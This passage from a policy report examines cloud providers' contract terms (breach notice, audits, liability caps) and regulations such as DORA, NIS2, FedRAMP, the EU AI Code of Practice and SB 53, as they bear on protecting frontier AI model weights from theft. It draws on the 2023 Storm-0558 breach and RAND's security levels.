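| Security | Reasonable and appropriate measures | Listed measures, which Google may change but not materially weaken | Appropriate measures that meet three international security standards |
| Breach notice | Without undue delay, for personal data | Promptly and without undue delay, for customer data generally | Promptly and without undue delay, for customer data and most support data |
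| Audit by the customer | The customer may instruct AWS to carry out its usual yearly audit | Only if privacy law requires it; Google may charge a fee | Only if privacy law requires more than Microsoft's own reports offer; the customer pays |

Microsoft (2026) has since replaced this addendum, most recently in November 2026. Under the 2025 text, the version in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription applies until that subscription ends, so some customers may still have the older terms. AWS can change its agreement at any time by posting a new one.

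In May 2026, Microsoft cut the notice it gives before bringing in a new AI vendor with access to customer data from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). A developer would have those 30 days to check the new vendor's security before it gained access.

### Whether breach notice covers model weights

A provider's duty to report a theft can depend on how it defines customer data. Microsoft's 2025 definition includes all files and software that a customer provides through the company's online services. Google distinguishes customer data from the personal data within it, and promises notice for both. Model weights stored with either company would very probably count as customer data.

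Amazon's published promise looks narrower. The AWS Service Terms (2026) apply the company's data processing addendum only when customers process "Customer Data" as the addendum defines it. According to an older AWS guide to European privacy law, the addendum covers personal data, and AWS uses the same definition for its European cloud.

Weights are not ordinarily personal data, although European privacy regulators have accepted that some trained models may contain personal data. If an intruder at Amazon copied only Quillmoor's weights, the addendum might not require Amazon to tell Quillmoor. Amazon would very likely tell an important customer anyway, but a frontier developer has good reason to negotiate a broader clause.

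AWS also excludes resource names, labels and access rules from the content it promises to help secure, and it recommends that customers keep confidential information out of them. An intruder in the control plane could see these details immediately, so Quillmoor should give its storage areas names that reveal little.

Microsoft's 2025 terms cover data that customers give to technical support, but requests that support staff escalate to a product engineering team come under separate commitments. This gap matters for secrets in support tickets because staff tend to escalate the hardest problems, and customers are most likely to hand over a working key in those cases.

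### When the clock starts

None of the three breach clauses gives a deadline in hours. In its guidance on European privacy law, Microsoft refers to a 72-hour timeline and allows for cases in which it believes notifying a customer would increase the risk to others. For its support services, Microsoft starts the notification process when it declares a personal data breach.

Declaring a breach can take time. In the 2023 intrusion, Storm-0558 had already had access to the Commerce Department's mail for 17 days when Microsoft told the department it was a victim, according to logs that Microsoft later gave the department and that the Cyber Safety Review Board described. Microsoft could reasonably argue that it notified the department soon after identifying it as a victim.

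All three providers also state that a notice is not an admission of fault. This benefits customers too, because a provider that feared legal consequences from every warning would wait longer to send one.

### What a customer could audit

Providers hire independent auditors, usually every year, to check their compliance with a recognised security standard. Customers can read at least some of the results, often under a confidentiality agreement. The audits are useful evidence of general competence, but Microsoft's cloud was already undergoing such audits while it still accepted the 2016 signing key.

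A Google or Microsoft customer's right to conduct its own audit depends on privacy law, so an AI developer might have that right for its users' conversations but not for its model weights. Google may reject an auditor that competes with it, and Microsoft does not let auditors see systems that are not involved in the services the customer buys. Auditors could presumably inspect Microsoft's signing system, since sign-in depends on it, but Microsoft and the customer must first agree on the audit's scope.

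Customers of AWS's European cloud can ask for a different kind of audit. If AWS refuses, they may end the contract, but this does little for a developer that has nowhere else to run its models.

### Who pays after a theft

Under its standard agreement, AWS limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that caused the loss. It accepts no liability for the value of the customer's content or for lost profits. Limits based on a year's fees are common in cloud contracts.

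Suppose Quillmoor pays 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month to store its 2 terabytes of weights, or about $550 a year. If the storage service alone caused the theft, Quillmoor might recover at most $550 under these terms. A court might also count other services, such as key management or the training machines, which would raise the limit enormously. But the exclusion for the value of content would still rule out recovery for the main loss.

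The agreement also makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. If an intruder used a forged identity in Quillmoor's account, the dispute would therefore depend on whether Amazon had taken reasonable precautions. Customers also agree to defend Amazon against outside claims about their use of its services. If Quillmoor's users sued Amazon over stolen conversations, Amazon might ask Quillmoor to pay for the defence.

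There is a fair case for these limits. A company that charges $550 to store some files cannot insure contents worth billions, and it usually doesn't know what the files are. If it had to insure them, it would charge every customer much more. But a provider pays only a small part of what a theft costs its customers, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend more on security. The fear of losing customers is probably a stronger incentive, though long contracts weaken it.

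Insurance may not cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could do so. The warning was about harm from AI in general, which could include harm from a stolen model.

Leaving a provider would also be difficult. Even Anthropic can end its contracts with the three large clouds only after a serious breach that the provider has failed to remedy. AWS's standard terms give the party at fault 30 days to remedy a breach. Microsoft closed the actor token flaw in three days, and a provider that moved as fast could argue that it had remedied any breach, even though the thief would still have the customer's weights.

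### Why the 2023 warnings failed

Prompt notice of a compromise doesn't help if the recipient dismisses it. In 2023, Microsoft warned Storm-0558's victims by text message, email to their recovery accounts, pop-ups in an authenticator app and special notices about state-backed attacks. Some victims told the FBI they had thought the warnings were spam.

Congressman Don Bacon thought the password email he received was fraudulent, so he avoided its link. He did not learn what had happened until the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it had identified. In Britain, Microsoft sent notices to 63 prominent people, and the National Cyber Security Centre individually briefed those in the most sensitive cases because it worried that some would ignore the messages.

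Microsoft's standard terms would still allow a notice like the one Bacon distrusted. Microsoft may deliver warnings "by any means Microsoft selects, including via email", and customers are solely responsible for keeping their contact details current. AWS has a nearly identical clause for its European cloud.

Legal and contractual limits also slowed Microsoft's contact with the government. Microsoft could not freely share information about victims without their consent. It gave the FBI a list of affected US accounts on July 10, more than three weeks after the State Department's call. Microsoft initially could not give agencies the names of employees whose personal accounts Storm-0558 had entered, and it recommended that the government obtain a warrant.

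These limits protect people's privacy, but they would create a problem for an AI developer. If intruders read its researchers' personal email, the provider might be unable to tell the developer, which could then miss a leaked password or an attempt to recruit someone. A developer could ask key staff to consent in advance to sharing such warnings.

Microsoft was also reluctant to share data with CISA until it was more certain of the cause, and CISA eventually contacted Microsoft first. Microsoft then named the Commerce Department as a victim in a public blog post without warning the department.

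The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended sending victims an instantly recognisable phone alert, like the "amber alerts" that US authorities send about abducted children. It also wanted providers to confirm that high-risk victims had received the warning, and to report suspected state-backed intrusions to the US government even when no law required it. According to Lewis Silkin (2024), CISA planned to bring the major providers together to agree on security practices and regularly attest that they followed them.

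A much simpler arrangement would work for an AI developer. The provider could phone a named person who is available at any hour, and that person could call back on a number the two companies agreed on in advance.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels that developers and regulators could use to describe how well model weights are protected. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should usually stop, and described those attackers partly by the resources they could put into a single operation.

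| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
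| 5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard fit best at level 4. Either might rise to level 5 if its government made a frontier model a top priority.

RAND's security levels cover all the protection around the weights, including at any provider that holds them. A developer could meet level 4 in its own offices and still fall well short if its cloud provider left an old signing key in use. One of RAND's main recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems. A developer that sells its model through several clouds has understandable commercial reasons for doing so, but it puts copies on more systems.

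### Whether developers' safety frameworks cover their providers

In their published safety frameworks, frontier developers commit to stronger protections as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has prompted the most direct argument about cloud providers.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the passage quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the standard is meant to stop attackers including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state.

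The post argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that this includes teams at the companies hosting its weights, some of which compete with it. The post concludes that Anthropic is unlikely to be robust against these teams and is therefore probably violating its policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the post, but the author was unsure how to interpret it.

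The claim that a host sets the upper limit on the security of the weights is too strong, because a customer-held key and confidential computing could make the weights safer than the rest of the host's systems. But Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that it protects Claude this way. Without such protection, the post's argument is convincing for any host whose administrators can read a running machine's memory.

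The dispute also depends on whether a host's administrator counts as a corporate spy, whom the standard covers, or as a sophisticated insider, whom it does not. Anthropic's policy treated data-centre operators as outside suppliers rather than insiders, and required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. This favours the post's reading.

The ASL-3 standard therefore covered a compromised provider but excluded many of the attackers most likely to compromise one. It would cover a criminal gang that broke into Amazon, but almost certainly not Storm-0558, which used a stolen signing key. Midnight Blizzard is harder to classify, because it got into Microsoft by guessing passwords, a common technique, but then chose its targets carefully.

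The other developers' frameworks are less specific on this point. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels based on RAND's scale, so in principle a weakness at a host would count against the company in meeting them. Google DeepMind has less need to address outside providers because Google owns its data centres, but Google would still have to protect the model weights from an intruder in its cloud business.

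In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. It did not single out cloud providers, although it rents some of its capacity. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI required stronger security controls for models that reached its "High" capability threshold. Developers revise these documents often, and it would be useful for them to explain whether their commitments still hold if an intruder controls a cloud provider's sign-in system.

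### Rules that apply to providers

EU financial regulators have some of the strongest powers over cloud providers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets them supervise technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies for this supervision, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

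The regulators can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to cooperate risks daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. In serious cases, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a service. The regulators have no mandate to protect AI developers, but banks and developers use many of the same systems. If an inspection led Microsoft to narrow the scope of each signing key, AI developers that use Entra ID would benefit too.

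A broader EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud providers and many other companies to give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. EU countries had until October 2024 to turn it into national law, and many were late. The directive's deadlines are firmer than those in the standard contracts, but the reports go to a public authority, and customers may hear later.

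The closest equivalent in the United States is FedRAMP, a programme dating from 2011 that uses NIST security controls to assess cloud services before federal agencies use them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the existing rules did not consistently require sound handling of signing keys or tokens. The board proposed special expert reviews after serious incidents, regular re-examination of old approvals, and making its advice on free logs a condition of the programme.

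These changes would probably influence providers more than lawsuits do, because a provider that lost its approval could lose federal customers. How much AI developers benefited would depend on whether providers made the same improvements in their commercial clouds. Microsoft keeps separate signing keys for its government clouds, so a fix there does not automatically reach its commercial cloud.

### Rules that apply to developers

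The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and any others they expect. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. This deadline does not help if a cloud or identity provider never tells the developer about the breach. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying obligations with fines.

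California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model quietly without triggering that provision, and a provider-level intrusion would most likely lead to this kind of theft. The European rule is better suited to such cases.

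The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. An auditor could ask each company who holds its encryption keys and whether its approvers sign in through its cloud provider. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although they host several of these companies' models. Unless the audits extend to suppliers, they could show that a developer depends on Azure without showing whether Azure is secure enough to rely on.

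The EU's supervision of providers and a stricter FedRAMP are the most likely of these measures to change how a provider secures its systems. The EU code and SB 53 put pressure on developers, who can pass some of it on to their suppliers. The standard contracts mostly determine who pays, which is usually the customer.

Frontier developers can ask for much better contracts. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276 billion, and few customers have more influence over their suppliers. It could ask each provider to report any intrusion into its signing systems or control plane, whatever data the intruder touched, and to share logs of the provider's own access. It could also ask for the right to end the contract if the provider cannot explain how a signing key was lost, as Microsoft could not after its 2023 breach.
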